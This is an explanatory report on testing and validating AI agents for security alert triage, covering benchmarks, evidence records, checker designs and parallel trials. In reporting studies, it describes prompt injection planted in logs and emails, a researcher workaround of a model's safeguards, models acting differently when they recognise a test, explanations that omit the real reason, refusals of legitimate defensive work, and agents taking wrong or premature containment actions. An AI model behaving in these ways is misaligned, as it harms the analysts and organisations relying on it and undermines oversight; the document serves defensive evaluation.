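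The wording of a question can affect the agent's answer. In one case, the researchers originally asked for the address responsible for a port scan, in which an attacker tries many entry points on a machine to see which are open. GPT-4o-mini picked the address with the most traffic, which was wrong. When the researchers first asked whether there was any evidence of a scan, it examined the pattern of connections and identified the right address. A team writing its own cases should avoid wording that assumes an attack took place, because the agent won't have that hint on a live alert.

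Tests that make the agent search through more data tend to produce lower scores. In *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025), agents query 57 tables of security logs to answer questions about an attack, and the best model scored 0.606 out of 1. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) is harder still because it gives agents no alert to start from. According to the security conference Black Hat MEA, agents had 50 queries to find the exact times of malicious events among 75,000 to 135,000 records. All eleven models failed, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, found 4.49% of the events. Some treated the search as complete and stopped before using all their queries. Simbian, which made the test, sells AI tools for SOCs and argues that a model isn't enough without such tools. Still, the result matters to any team that wants its agent to also notice attacks that raised no alert.

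### Scoring responses as well as verdicts

An agent can reach the correct verdict and still isolate the wrong machine, so the team also has to record the actions it proposes and what they would affect. *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026) sets out a format in which the agent lists each containment action with the machines, addresses, accounts and services it would affect.

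*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four models on 40 simulated break-ins each. An attacker sends a phishing email, uses a stolen password, moves to another machine and tries to copy data out, and keeps going while the agent investigates. The agent has 15 steps in which to search logs, isolate machines, block addresses or reset accounts. Some of the emails and logs contain planted instructions meant to mislead the agent.

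GPT-5.2 took containment action in all 40 cases, typically at the fourth step, and took at least one wrong action in 82.5% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 waited until about the eleventh step and acted wrongly in 45% of cases, but it contained nothing in 37.5%, although every case was a real attack. All four models correctly identified the threat when they acted, but roughly three in ten of their actions hit other targets. Between 37.5% and 54.2% of the actions came after the agent had looked up trustworthy evidence about the target.

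These results far exceed an allowance of 2 wrongful isolations in 100. They may exaggerate the problem, because the instructions listed every containment tool with examples of its use, which could have encouraged the models to act. Even so, they suggest the opposite failing from ALERT-BENCH, where the agents dismissed alerts too readily. A team can't assume that an agent cautious in triage will be cautious in containment, or the reverse, so each action class needs its own replay.

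*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) tested recovery plans by giving 23 models disk copies of ten compromised machines, along with the alerts. By design, only 30–40% of the attacker's actions had raised an alert, and the rest had left traces only on the disk. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, scoring 79.0% for finding the problems and 65.7% for its plans to fix them. GPT-5.5 scored 70.7% and 36.0%. No model found and fixed everything on any machine.

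The models' plans usually began with the right steps, such as killing the malicious program and deleting its file, but left out changing the stolen passwords and checking that the business service still worked. An attacker who still has a working password can come back, so a team should score a plan on whether it includes every step needed to shut the attacker out and confirm that the service works.

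The top score also needs adjusting, because Claude Opus 4.7 refused every attempt at one of the ten machines on safety grounds and Wang and colleagues averaged its score over the other nine. Counting the refusal as zero would lower its results to about 71% and 59%. GPT-5 similarly treated Jajodia and colleagues' defensive questions as a policy violation, and they used a known trick to get round its safeguards. A SOC can't rely on such a workaround during an attack, so it should count a refusal as a failure. It should also repeat the whole replay whenever the supplier changes the model. In *SecRespond*, the Claude Opus models improved with each version, but Kimi K2.6 scored 43.0% on planning, compared with 50.7% for K2.5.

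### Leaked answers and recognisable tests

A model may do well on a public test because the answers were in its training data. SIABench was clearly exposed to this problem, called data leakage, because its investigations come from security training websites and people have posted the solutions online. Jajodia and colleagues reworded the descriptions, removed company and user names, and gave the files neutral names. They also tested models on challenges published after the models' training data ended. On seven of these, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 60% of the questions and GPT-4o 37%, compared with 71% and 58% on the main set.

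The researchers take the unchanged ranking as a sign that leakage had little influence. That seems too generous, because both scores fell and leakage would explain the drop just as well as harder questions would. However, GPT-5 correctly answered 17 of 20 questions from even later challenges, about as well as it did on the main set. The check didn't cover the triage cases, where GPT-5 scored 98%. Those cases also come from public datasets, and a model that had learnt which addresses belong to the attacker could answer without investigating.

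The recordings behind ALERT-BENCH have also been public for years, so GPT-4.1 may have seen them in training. That can hardly have helped it much, since its miss rates were 40% or higher.

A SOC's own incidents are safer to test with than published ones, provided that the supplier hasn't trained on them and the team hasn't published them. But if the team adjusts the agent's instructions until it passes 60 recorded attacks, those 60 no longer show how the agent will handle a new one, so the team must keep some incidents unused until the final test. It should also keep all the alerts from one incident in the same set, because alerts from the same scan look so alike that adjusting the agent on half of them would reveal the answers to the rest.

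Recent models also often identify a task as a possible test, and may then behave more carefully. Realistic names, ordinary background activity and believable timing remove some of the clues, but a good score on a replay can still overstate how carefully the agent will work on live alerts.

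## Written reasons and independent checks of the agent's findings

Nobody knows the right answer to a live alert yet, so a team can only judge the agent's conclusion by the evidence that comes with it. The agent should therefore leave a record that someone else can check piece by piece. A fluent explanation such as "The login is consistent with business travel" helps little, because it could describe a thief's login just as well, and a reviewer who doubts it has to start the investigation again.

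### What a usable record contains

The table shows a short record for the finance employee's alert, with some invented details. Each number beginning with Q refers to a saved query, and each entry number refers to one line in the logs.

| Part | Content | Can a reviewer rerun it? |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Probable account takeover; escalate | No, it is a judgement |
| Claim 1 | At 07:50 the account signed in from Portugal, for the first time in 90 days (Q1, entry A-4471) | Yes |
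| Claim 2 | At 07:56 somebody added a new phone for approving sign-ins (Q2, entry A-4498) | Yes |
| Claim 3 | At 08:02 laptop FIN-022 started a program that no other machine has run in 90 days (Q3, entry E-9310) | Yes |
| Harmless explanations considered | Business trip: none in the calendar, and FIN-022 was on the London office network at 07:50 (Q4, Q5). Replacement phone: no request at the help desk (Q6) | The queries, yes; whether they rule the explanations out, no |
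| Searched for but not found | Sign-ins to other accounts from the same address in the previous 24 hours (Q7, which does find entry A-4471) | Yes |
| Not searched | Mail-forwarding rules, because the agent can't read the mail logs. Nobody has phoned the employee | No, a person has to fill these gaps |
| Proposed action | End the account's sessions, remove the new phone, isolate FIN-022 | No, but a program can check that the targets match the claims |
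| How to undo it | Reconnect FIN-022 in the EDR; the employee signs in again and re-registers the phone if it was theirs | Only by rehearsing it |

The record distinguishes "not found" from "not searched" because the agents in the ALERT-BENCH replay test often dismissed attacks after empty searches. Q7 also has a built-in control, since it should return at least the login that started the case. If that login were missing, the absence of other logins would not be evidence that none occurred.

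Evidence also has to be about the thing the agent acts on. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that refunds one charge after looking up another. Even if the two amounts are equal, the agent hasn't established the amount of the charge it refunds. Similarly, a search on laptop FIN-220 provides no evidence about laptop FIN-022.

The agent's conclusion needs its own field with a fixed set of values. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had models play poker and compared each model's stated decision with its actual move. When Wang extracted the decision from free text, the two seemed to conflict in 22–26% of cases. The rate fell to 0.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner when the models put the decision in a marked field, so most of the apparent conflicts had come from misreading the text.

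Queries should use exact start and end times, since "the last 24 hours" will cover different events tomorrow. Saving the results also makes sense, because some logs arrive late and others expire.

A dismissal needs the same record, even though the agent is only proposing to close the alert. If the agent's reason is that the employee is travelling, the record should cite a log entry that supports this, such as a laptop connection from the conference hotel.

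### Why a persuasive account is not proof

Every claim in an agent's record can be true without being the reason for its verdict. Suppose a colleague has written "probably travelling again" on the ticket. The agent might dismiss the alert because of that note but cite only the login history as its reason. A reviewer who checked the history would find it accurate, but wouldn't learn that the agent would have escalated the alert without the note.

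Researchers test for this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to one answer. If the hint changes the model's choice, a faithful explanation would mention the hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, cites an earlier study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young tested 12 models with downloadable weights on 498 questions, and their rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. For hints that appealed to the user's opinion, which resemble the note on the ticket, the overall rate was 53.9%.

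The models acknowledged the hint more often in their thinking text, which they write before the answer, than in the answer itself (about 87.5% versus about 28.6% in a keyword search). A team should therefore keep the thinking text if the supplier provides it.

The tests used exam questions and did not include the strongest current models. The rates also depend on how researchers classify the explanations, and three methods gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same cases. So a SOC can't use the figures to estimate how often its own agent leaves out the real reason, but they make it unwise to assume that this is rare.

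Reasoning can also sound responsible when the output is wrong. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), models had to stay faithful to a source document. In 65.1% of Claude Sonnet's cases with one set of sources, the model reasoned that the source was misinformation and then departed from it in its output. If a security agent reasoned in the same way that an inconvenient log entry was an error, a reviewer would find the mistake hard to catch by reading the reasoning, because it would look careful.

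Still, the written reasoning often influences what a model does next. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested this with small models that had to move files but leave locked ones alone. When the researchers swapped in reasoning written for a version of the task where the file was unlocked, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases. Reading the reasoning is therefore a worthwhile way to look for mistakes, but finding none doesn't prove that the verdict is correct.

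A more direct test is to replay a recorded alert without the key log entry the agent cited and see whether the verdict changes. Lin and colleagues ran a similar test on three agents using 43 office and technical tasks, making one decisive record unavailable in each task. The agents still acted in 46.5–53.5% of the runs they completed. In nearly all of those runs, the agent queried the tool that should have returned the record, though not necessarily before acting.

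An unchanged verdict can be justified if the remaining entries are enough to support it. But if the agent still recommends isolating the laptop after the team has removed all three claims, those claims can hardly be its reason.

### What a program can check, and what needs a second analyst

The cheapest independent check is an ordinary program that reruns the agent's queries and compares the results with the agent's claims. It doesn't use the agent's written argument, so persuasive writing can't affect the outcome, and it can check every record. It would catch an invented log entry, a wrong time, or a request to isolate a machine that none of the claims mention.

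Such a program can also check whether an agent gathered the necessary evidence before it acted. Lin and colleagues built SafeActBench, a set of 656 tasks in areas such as customer service, infrastructure and healthcare administration. For each action, they listed the facts that an agent had to establish first, and a program replayed the agent's steps to see whether the agent had established them. They tested five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each with two sets of supporting software. On tasks that called for one action, 37.0–66.9% of attempts to act came before the evidence was complete. When the evidence was complete, nine of the ten combinations of model and software acted correctly at least 93% of the time.

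This suggests a simple requirement for containment. The software that carries out the agent's requests could block the isolation of a laptop until the record contains, for example, a check of who uses the laptop and evidence of a suspicious program on it within the past hour. Someone has to write a list of required evidence for each class of action, which is tedious, but the team has already sorted actions into classes.

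Asking an agent whether a proposed action is justified doesn't replace the gate. Lin and colleagues tested three of the combinations on the same single-action cases in two ways. The agents judged a ready-made proposal correctly at least 95% of the time, but succeeded in at most 52% of cases when they had to gather the evidence and act themselves.

A program can confirm that entry A-4498 exists, but it can't confirm that a thief added the phone or tell whether the agent should have searched somewhere else. For that the team needs a second analyst, who gets the alert and access to the logs and writes down a conclusion before seeing the agent's verdict or reasons. The analyst has to see those last because explanations can mislead. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which readers given a convincing but wrong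 explanation did worse than readers given none.

Blind review takes as long as an investigation, so a team can do it only for a sample. If one in a hundred closed alerts involved a real attack, a random sample of 50 has only about a 40% chance of including one (1 − 0.99^50). The team can improve the odds by reviewing extra cases from the riskiest dismissals, such as those that followed searches that returned nothing. It should count these cases separately, because including them would distort the estimate of the overall error rate.

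### When the model reviews its own work

Asking the agent to check its own decisions takes almost no effort to set up, but it made the results worse in ALERT-BENCH. Tsegai and colleagues compared decisions before and after review in the two approaches that include a review step. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong decisions but introduced 79 new errors, and Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 but introduced 132.

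Most of Self-Refine's changes turned dismissals into escalations, and its false alarms rose from 8 to 65. It had retrieved no new record in 74 of its 95 changes, so it was usually reinterpreting evidence it already had. Chain-of-Verification mostly turned escalations into dismissals, so the number of attack alerts it caught fell from 121 to 67. A team therefore can't assume that self-review's mistakes will be false alarms rather than missed attacks.

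Starting a new session for the review may help a little, but the evidence is clearer that a second review in the same session doesn't help. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 pieces of code and text containing 150 planted errors. Reviews were scored by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that were correct. A review in a new session scored 28.6%, while a second review in the session that produced the work scored 21.7%. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which is not significantly different from the score in a new session.

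A fresh session also doesn't remove the model's own blind spots. In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six small models answered questions about medical images and then judged the answers in new sessions. They accepted 71% of the wrong answers. After adjusting for each model's general leniency, the odds of a model accepting its own mistakes were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher than for other models' mistakes. Hiding the first answer and asking the model to solve the problem again didn't fix this, because the model repeated essentially the same error 79% of the time.

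Jin and colleagues got better results with a narrower question. They reduced each disputed answer to one visible detail that could prove it wrong, and had the model report that detail without telling it which answer was being checked. This caught 23.9% of the wrongly accepted answers but also rejected 12.1% of the rightly accepted ones. Medical images are very different from security logs, but the method carries over easily. For example, "Was FIN-022 on the office network at 07:50?" is a better question for a checker than "Is this verdict right?", and a program may be able to answer it.

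### AIDA: a challenger and a judge

Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA in response to the self-review results. It splits an investigation among four roles that share a ledger, a running record to which they can add entries but in which they can't change or delete any. One alert goes through these steps:

1. The Strategist, a language model, decides what evidence it needs and requests a search.
2. The Executor, an ordinary program, runs the search and writes the result to the ledger. It records a search that failed differently from one that worked and found nothing.
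3. After at most five searches, the Strategist has to commit to a verdict and cite the ledger entries that support it.
4. The Adversary receives the verdict and the evidence but not the Strategist's private reasoning. It checks whether the cited facts are really in the ledger, and can object that the evidence contradicts the verdict or that something important is missing.
5. The Judge weighs the verdict and the objection against the evidence. To escalate, it needs concrete signs of an attack. To dismiss, it needs a positive harmless explanation or a search thorough enough to justify closing the alert. If neither is available, it can order another round, up to a total of three.

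In one published case, a mailbox had seven successful logins in three minutes from an internal address. The Strategist called this an attack, with a confidence of 0.95, because the logins came too fast for a person. The Adversary objected that the ledger contained no failed logins or outside address, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert. But the ledger contained only successful logins, so it didn't confirm that a mail program was responsible, and a thief who already had the password wouldn't produce failed logins either. A cautious reviewer would want one more query to identify the program that made the connections.

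AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%, compared with 40.4% for the best of the five simpler approaches. It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, more than any of the others, but attacks made up 18.0% of the sample. Only 12 of the 230 alerts it sent to analysts were harmless, which is about 1.2% of all the harmless alerts in the sample. If the same rate held in a SOC where 1 alert in 100 is an attack, slightly more than half of the escalations would be false alarms, though the queue would still be manageable.

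The misses included one of the two alerts from when the attacker gained administrator rights. An investigation took 12.7 seconds on average and cost about 11 cents.

Tsegai and colleagues tested which roles mattered by removing each in turn and rerunning a subset of 300 alerts, 54 of them from attacks. The counts below are calculated from the rates they report.

| Version | Who decides | Attack alerts missed, of 54 | False alarms, of 246 | Tokens per alert |
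|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist alone | Strategist | 4 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Without the Judge | Adversary | 3 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Without the Adversary | Judge | 2 | 4 | 15,383 |
| Full AIDA | Judge | 4 | 1 | 36,988 |

Removing the Judge raised false alarms from one to nine and lowered the F1 score from 0.952 to 0.895, which suggests that the role assigned to object shouldn't also make the decision. The full version's advantage over the other two could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that the Adversary is worth including.

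The table also suggests that the challenge and the ruling did little to prevent missed attacks. The Strategist alone missed as many as the full system. In the main test, the Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time correctly dismissing a false alarm. It never caught an attack that the Strategist had proposed to dismiss, and it never ordered a second round.

Most of the improvement in the miss rate must therefore come from how the Strategist works. Its instructions are to treat dismissal as the riskier decision and to try other searches when the first ones return little. They also include a warning that the alert's text may be the only signal for scanning alerts, and 223 of the 225 attack alerts came from scans. The researchers adjusted the instructions using 170 other alerts from the same recording, so the instructions may fit this attack unusually well. A SOC can try similar instructions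 on its existing agent before paying for four roles, since the Strategist alone used less than a fifth of the tokens.

AIDA also performed well on a second recording with different attacks, where it caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms. Its performance depends heavily on the model, though. On the 300-alert subset, the small Qwen3.5 9B matched GPT-4.1's F1 score of 0.952, but Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.098. In further rounds, Llama 3.1 8B corrected 18 wrong decisions but made 33 correct ones wrong.

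Dividing the roles has also helped less on another task. Pavlíček and colleagues tested a similar procedure on 300 factual claims, each with a fixed packet of evidence. Two roles proposed quotations for and against the claim, a program checked that the quotations were real, and an auditor assessed them without knowing what the proposers had concluded. A single reading by a small model got 186 claims right, and a majority vote of five readings got 196. The procedure got only 164, largely because it declined to decide on 132 claims. Falling back on the single reading when the procedure reached no verdict raised the total to 195, no better than the vote at a similar cost.

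Voting didn't help in ALERT-BENCH, probably because its agents had to find the evidence themselves, whereas Pavlíček and colleagues supplied it. Voting can correct an occasional careless reading of the evidence, but if every run searches badly, the majority answer will still be wrong.

### CORTEX: dividing the investigation

*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) also uses several agents, but it divides the work by type of alert and has no challenger. An orchestrator manages the process, and a behaviour-analysis agent sends each alert to a suitable workflow, such as one for unusual logins or one for changes to sign-in methods. Evidence agents then run the workflow's queries. Finally, a reasoning agent combines the results into a report and escalates the alert if any workflow calls for it.

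Some workflows end in a fixed rule, which makes the verdict easy to check. CORTEX always escalates when somebody removes a sign-in method from an account, and it escalates when somebody adds one unless the account is new. A reviewer can recompute the verdict from whether the method was added or removed and whether the account is new. However, an attacker who knows the rule could take over a new employee's account and register a phone in the first week without triggering an escalation.

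Other workflows leave more to judgement. In one example, an account signs in from London at 10:15 and from New York at 10:45, and the reasoning agent concludes that the journey is impossible. Its instructions mention innocent causes such as a VPN, which can make a user in London appear to be in New York, but the published reasoning moves from the distance to the verdict without mentioning any. A record with a line for harmless explanations would have made that omission visible.

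Wei and colleagues tested CORTEX on investigations from working SOCs, which is an advantage over staged attacks. Its F1 score for alerts that needed action was 0.78, compared with 0.66 for a single agent with the same tools. The false-positive rate fell from 24.9% to 14.2%. CORTEX took a median of 152 seconds per alert instead of 45 and used nearly six times as many tokens. That is acceptable for most alerts, but 152 seconds is slow when an intruder moves on within a minute.

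These results are hard to compare with AIDA's. Wei and colleagues calculate the false-positive rate on the alerts that a system judged non-actionable, which is not the usual definition. They list the share of actionable alerts that were caught as one of their measures but don't report a figure, so the miss rate is unknown. They also didn't test whether the gain came from using several agents or from the expert rules in the workflows. Four of the seven authors work for Fluency Security, which has a commercial interest in the field.

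### Errors that the agent and its checker share

A checker adds little if it fails on the same alerts as the agent. Suppose the agent catches 90 of 100 recorded attacks, and a checker working separately also catches 90. If their errors were independent, about one attack would get past both, and they would give the same verdict on about 82. If the team finds that they give the same verdict on 94, seven attacks get past both.

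Pavlíček and colleagues use a measure of this overlap called error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here means the share of cases on which the agent and the checker are both right or both wrong. In the example, κ is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.67. A value of zero means their errors coincide only as often as chance predicts, and a value of one means they make errors on the same cases. A SOC can calculate κ from its own replays, which is safer than trusting a supplier's claim that the checker is independent.

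The evidence is mixed on whether using a different model for the checker keeps it from repeating the agent's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more alike among models from the same developer or with the same architecture, and also among more accurate models. A team that picks the two best models may therefore get less independence than it expects. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that specialised scoring models and general language models, when used as graders, tended to be wrong on the same cases.

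Other results are more encouraging. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 checked whether agents' work met a list of requirements. On average, only 16.1% of the three models' errors overlapped on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, reused the 150 planted errors. One review by the original model and one by a different model together caught 56.7% of them, while two reviews by the original model caught 42.7%. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the benefit may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

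Pavlíček and colleagues tested this most directly by replacing the auditor with a larger model and with one from another developer. Neither change made the verdicts more reliable or more independent. On balance, a different model is still worth trying if it is strong and the team measures the overlap.

Changing the model does not help when the agent and the checker rely on the same incomplete evidence. In the second AIDA recording, the one missed attack alert came from a scan that requested many web addresses. The Strategist searched only for the address in the alert, which occurred once, so it found nothing except the alert itself. The Adversary and the Judge saw the same ledger and agreed to dismiss the alert. Neither could run its own search, and a program that reran the Strategist's query would have confirmed the result. A search for everything the same visitor had requested would probably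 have exposed the scan. At least some checks should therefore start from the alert with fresh queries, as a blind analyst does.

Text that an attacker plants in the logs can also mislead both the agent and its checker. An intruder chooses the name of a malicious file, the web addresses a scan requests and often the user name in a failed login, so any of these can carry false information or hidden instructions. Wei and colleagues list vulnerability to such instructions among CORTEX's weaknesses. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, a 2026 survey by Ndichu, Ban and colleagues with 87 core studies, recommends measuring how well language-model tools resist hidden instructions and how often the tools produce made-up information.

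The record can mark which entries an outsider could have written. A program that compares times and machine names won't follow an instruction hidden in a file name, although a forged value can still cause it to give a wrong result. Before the agent dismisses an alert, at least one supporting claim should come from a source the suspected intruder can't write to. For the finance employee's login, that source could be the office network's record of where the laptop was connected, but not the device name supplied by the visitor's browser.

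## Running the agent in parallel with human analysts

In parallel running, the agent and the analysts investigate the same live alerts separately, and only the analysts' decisions take effect. This exposes the agent to things a replay leaves out, such as current attacks and logs that arrive late.

### Silent trials in medicine

Hospitals have used this method for years and call it a silent trial. *STEP* (2026), which presents software for running such trials on tissue slides, describes them as running a frozen AI system on live clinical data while keeping its predictions hidden from clinicians.

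Parallel running can expose failures that earlier tests missed. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) report one such failure in *The silent trial*. Their model used ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which kidneys had an obstruction that would need surgery. On images set aside from the original data, it had an AUROC of 0.90, meaning that it would rank a random obstructed kidney above a random unobstructed one 90% of the time. From August to December 2020, doctors treated new patients as usual while a separate research team recorded the model's predictions. On these patients, its AUROC fell to 0.50, which is no better than chance.

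At the chosen cut-off, the model flagged all 523 kidneys in the trial, so it missed none of the 136 real obstructions and would have looked perfect to anyone who checked only the miss rate.

The main cause was the format of the image files. Saving the new images in the old format raised the score to about 0.85. Kwong and colleagues then retrained the model with the trial's data and ran another silent trial on 711 kidneys, in which the model scored above 0.9. The second trial is better evidence because the first had guided the repair. A similar problem could easily occur in a SOC if a software update renames a field in the logs. The agent's searches would find nothing, but a replay on last year's logs would still work.

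A SOC could model its parallel run on the silent trials used to test medical AI. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covers 75 trials published from 2015 to 2025 and finds no formal guidelines for conducting them. Most studies reported technical scores, and far fewer checked the AI's outputs against what was wrong with the patients. Melissa McCradden, one of the reviewers, warns in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) that a tool that works in one hospital may not work in another. A SOC has the same reason to run its own trial, even if the supplier has run one elsewhere.

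### Setting up the run

A SOC can adapt the design as follows:

1. The team records the model version, instructions and search tools, and keeps them fixed. If any of them changes during the run, the count starts again.
2. The agent works under an account that can search logs but can't change anything, including tickets.
3. Each alert goes to the agent and to the analysts' normal queue at the same moment.
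4. Analysts investigate as usual, without access to the agent's output.
5. Both sides record a verdict, the action they would take and its targets. The system stamps each entry with the time and locks it.
6. A senior reviewer rules on every disagreement and on a random sample of agreements.

The agent and the analysts can accidentally learn each other's verdicts. If an analyst isolates the finance employee's laptop at 08:15 and the agent queries the EDR at 08:20, the isolation reveals the analyst's verdict. The agent should therefore either commit to a verdict before the analysts act or work from data that excludes their actions and notes.

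Analysts can also see the agent's conclusion before reaching their own. Elastic, which sells a SIEM, suggests letting its triage agent only add notes and tags at first, and comparing the results with what analysts would have done. This is a cautious way to introduce the agent, but the comparison isn't blind because an analyst who opens the alert can read the agent's note first. A shift-handover summary that mentions the agent's conclusion causes the same problem.

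A looser design lets people see the AI's answer after they have committed to their own. In *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024), five nurses and five junior doctors in Singapore finalised each clinical decision before putting the question to a chatbot. This order keeps the AI's answer from influencing the decision on that case and gives quick feedback. However, an analyst who has seen the agent's last fifty answers may start to think like it, so the looser design suits a pilot better than the main run.

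The timestamps should record when the agent and the analyst each started, as well as when they finished. The agent usually starts on an alert at once, but the alert may wait forty minutes before an analyst opens it. Without the start times, the team can't tell whether the agent investigates faster or only starts sooner.

The rule that the agent's output changes nothing should have one exception. If the agent escalates an alert that the analysts have closed, the reviewer should examine it within the hour and reopen it if necessary, because waiting for the end-of-month ruling could leave an attacker in the network. The comparison remains fair because the system locks both verdicts before the reviewer sees them.

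### Ruling on disagreements and agreements

The reviewer should look at the logs first, then read the two records without being told which one the agent wrote. They may still recognize the author from the writing style, which is another reason to put verdicts in fixed fields.

The reviewer's ruling needs more categories than "attack" and "harmless". Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, studied 115 million network alerts from the SOC of a US supercomputing centre, collected between 2018 and 2022. Only 0.01% related to successful attacks. At least 27% came from failed attempts, and 49% were "benign triggers", where the rule correctly matched an event that had a legitimate business reason. If analysts close failed attempts and the agent escalates them, the two will often disagree even though both understand what happened. The reviewer should therefore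 record what happened separately from what the right response was.

A reviewer who rules only on disagreements would miss every case in which the analyst and the agent made the same mistake. The ALERT-BENCH replay gives an idea of how many there could be. All five approaches that Tsegai and colleagues compared gave the same verdict on 937 of the 1,247 alerts. A reviewer who read only the other 310 would have missed 26 attack alerts that all five dismissed, more than a tenth of all the attack alerts. An analyst and an agent should differ more than five approaches built on one model, but they can still be wrong for the same reason. Both may lack the same log, for instance, or an agent that reads old tickets may learn the analysts' habit of closing a certain type of alert.

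Quality checks in SOCs offer a starting point for the sample of agreements. In *How to measure SOC quality*, Peters and Hencinski (2021) describe their company Expel's use of an industrial sampling standard. On a day with about 500 alerts, an inspector rechecks 20 against a check sheet, and the day fails if more than four have defects. In *Quality Assurance in Intezer's Autonomous SOC*, Tevet (2025) describes rechecking a random 5% of alerts, which would be 25 out of 500.

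Samples of this size can expose common faults, such as skipped steps, but not rare missed attacks. If one in 1,000 agreed dismissals hides an attack, a reviewer who checks 20 a day would find one every 50 days on average. Expel's *How does SOC quality management balance speed and accuracy?* now proposes using AI tools to check everything against a rubric. That would catch more skipped steps, but a checking model may miss the same attacks as the agent, so it can't replace the reviewer.

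Some verdicts also need correcting after later events. In Yang and colleagues' data, the SOC detected 66% of successful attacks on the same day and the rest later. A team should wait some weeks before finalising its counts, and reopen any alert that the agent and the analyst both dismissed if the same account or machine turns up in a later incident.

### How often analysts are wrong

Analysts' verdicts are an unreliable reference for judging an agent. In *'Give Me Structure'*, Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023) gave ten junior analysts at a commercial SOC a mixture of real alerts and alerts from simulated attacks. The five analysts with only the usual training correctly escalated the attack alerts in 29 of 44 judgements (66%), and individual results ranged from 3 out of 8 to 8 out of 9. The other five had learnt a structured procedure for investigating alerts and got 39 of 44 right (89%).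 Both groups were right about 95% of the harmless alerts.

An agent that caught every attack would therefore have agreed with the analysts with the usual training on only 66% of the attack alerts. A team that used agreement as the pass mark would score that agent lower than one that missed the same attacks as its analysts.

Some mistakes came from rules of thumb that didn't apply. One analyst dismissed a connection to an attacker's server because it contained only 10 packets. The analyst was applying a 50-packet cut-off that the SOC used for password-guessing attempts, which were unrelated to this alert.

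In *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*, Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025) also found that five analysts investigated in noticeably different ways. Some started with the rule behind the alert, while others went straight to the connection logs, hoping to close the case quickly.

Neither study reports how often two analysts gave the same verdict. If two analysts with the usual training made errors independently, they would agree on about 55% of attack alerts (0.66² + 0.34²). The real figure is probably higher, because some alerts are hard for everyone. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) measured agreement directly among clinicians. In one group, pairs who reviewed the same patient alerts gave the same answer 61–75% of the time, depending on the pair and the question.

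A SOC can measure how often its analysts agree by having two of them separately investigate the same few hundred alerts. If the two analysts agree on 70% of the alerts that either of them escalates, requiring the agent to agree with them on 95% makes no sense.

### Why 99% agreement can hide missed attacks

Suppose 10 of 1,000 alerts are real attacks and the analysts flag exactly those 10. The agent flags 5 of them, along with 5 harmless alerts. The agent and the analysts disagree on 10 alerts and agree on the other 99%, even though the agent missed half the attacks.

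Most of this agreement arises because the agent and the analysts both dismiss nearly everything. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance. It uses the same formula as the error consistency measure for agents and their checkers, but compares verdicts instead of errors.

Each side flags 1% of alerts. By chance, both would flag the same alert 0.01 × 0.01 of the time and both would dismiss it 0.99 × 0.99 of the time, so expected agreement is 0.9802. Kappa is therefore (0.99 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802), or about 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

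The table compares this agent with two others that have the same raw agreement.

| What the agent flags | Agreement with analysts | Kappa | Miss rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 attacks and 5 harmless alerts | 99% | 0.49 | 50% | 5 |
| Nothing | 99% | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| All 10 attacks and 10 harmless alerts | 99% | 0.66 | 0% | 10 |

Differences this large also occur in practice. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) compares how two companies' AI models fail at recommending products. The two sets of labels agreed 95.1% of the time, but the same label made up about 96% of each set, so chance alone would have produced 93.0% agreement. Kappa was only 0.29.

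A low kappa is a useful warning, but kappa is a poor basis for deciding whether an agent passes validation. It gives equal weight to missed attacks and false alarms, and it is imprecise when there are few attacks. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), which compares experts' ranking of AI security risks with recorded incidents, reports a kappa of 0.20 with an interval from −0.16 to 0.57, which ranges from slight disagreement to fairly good agreement.

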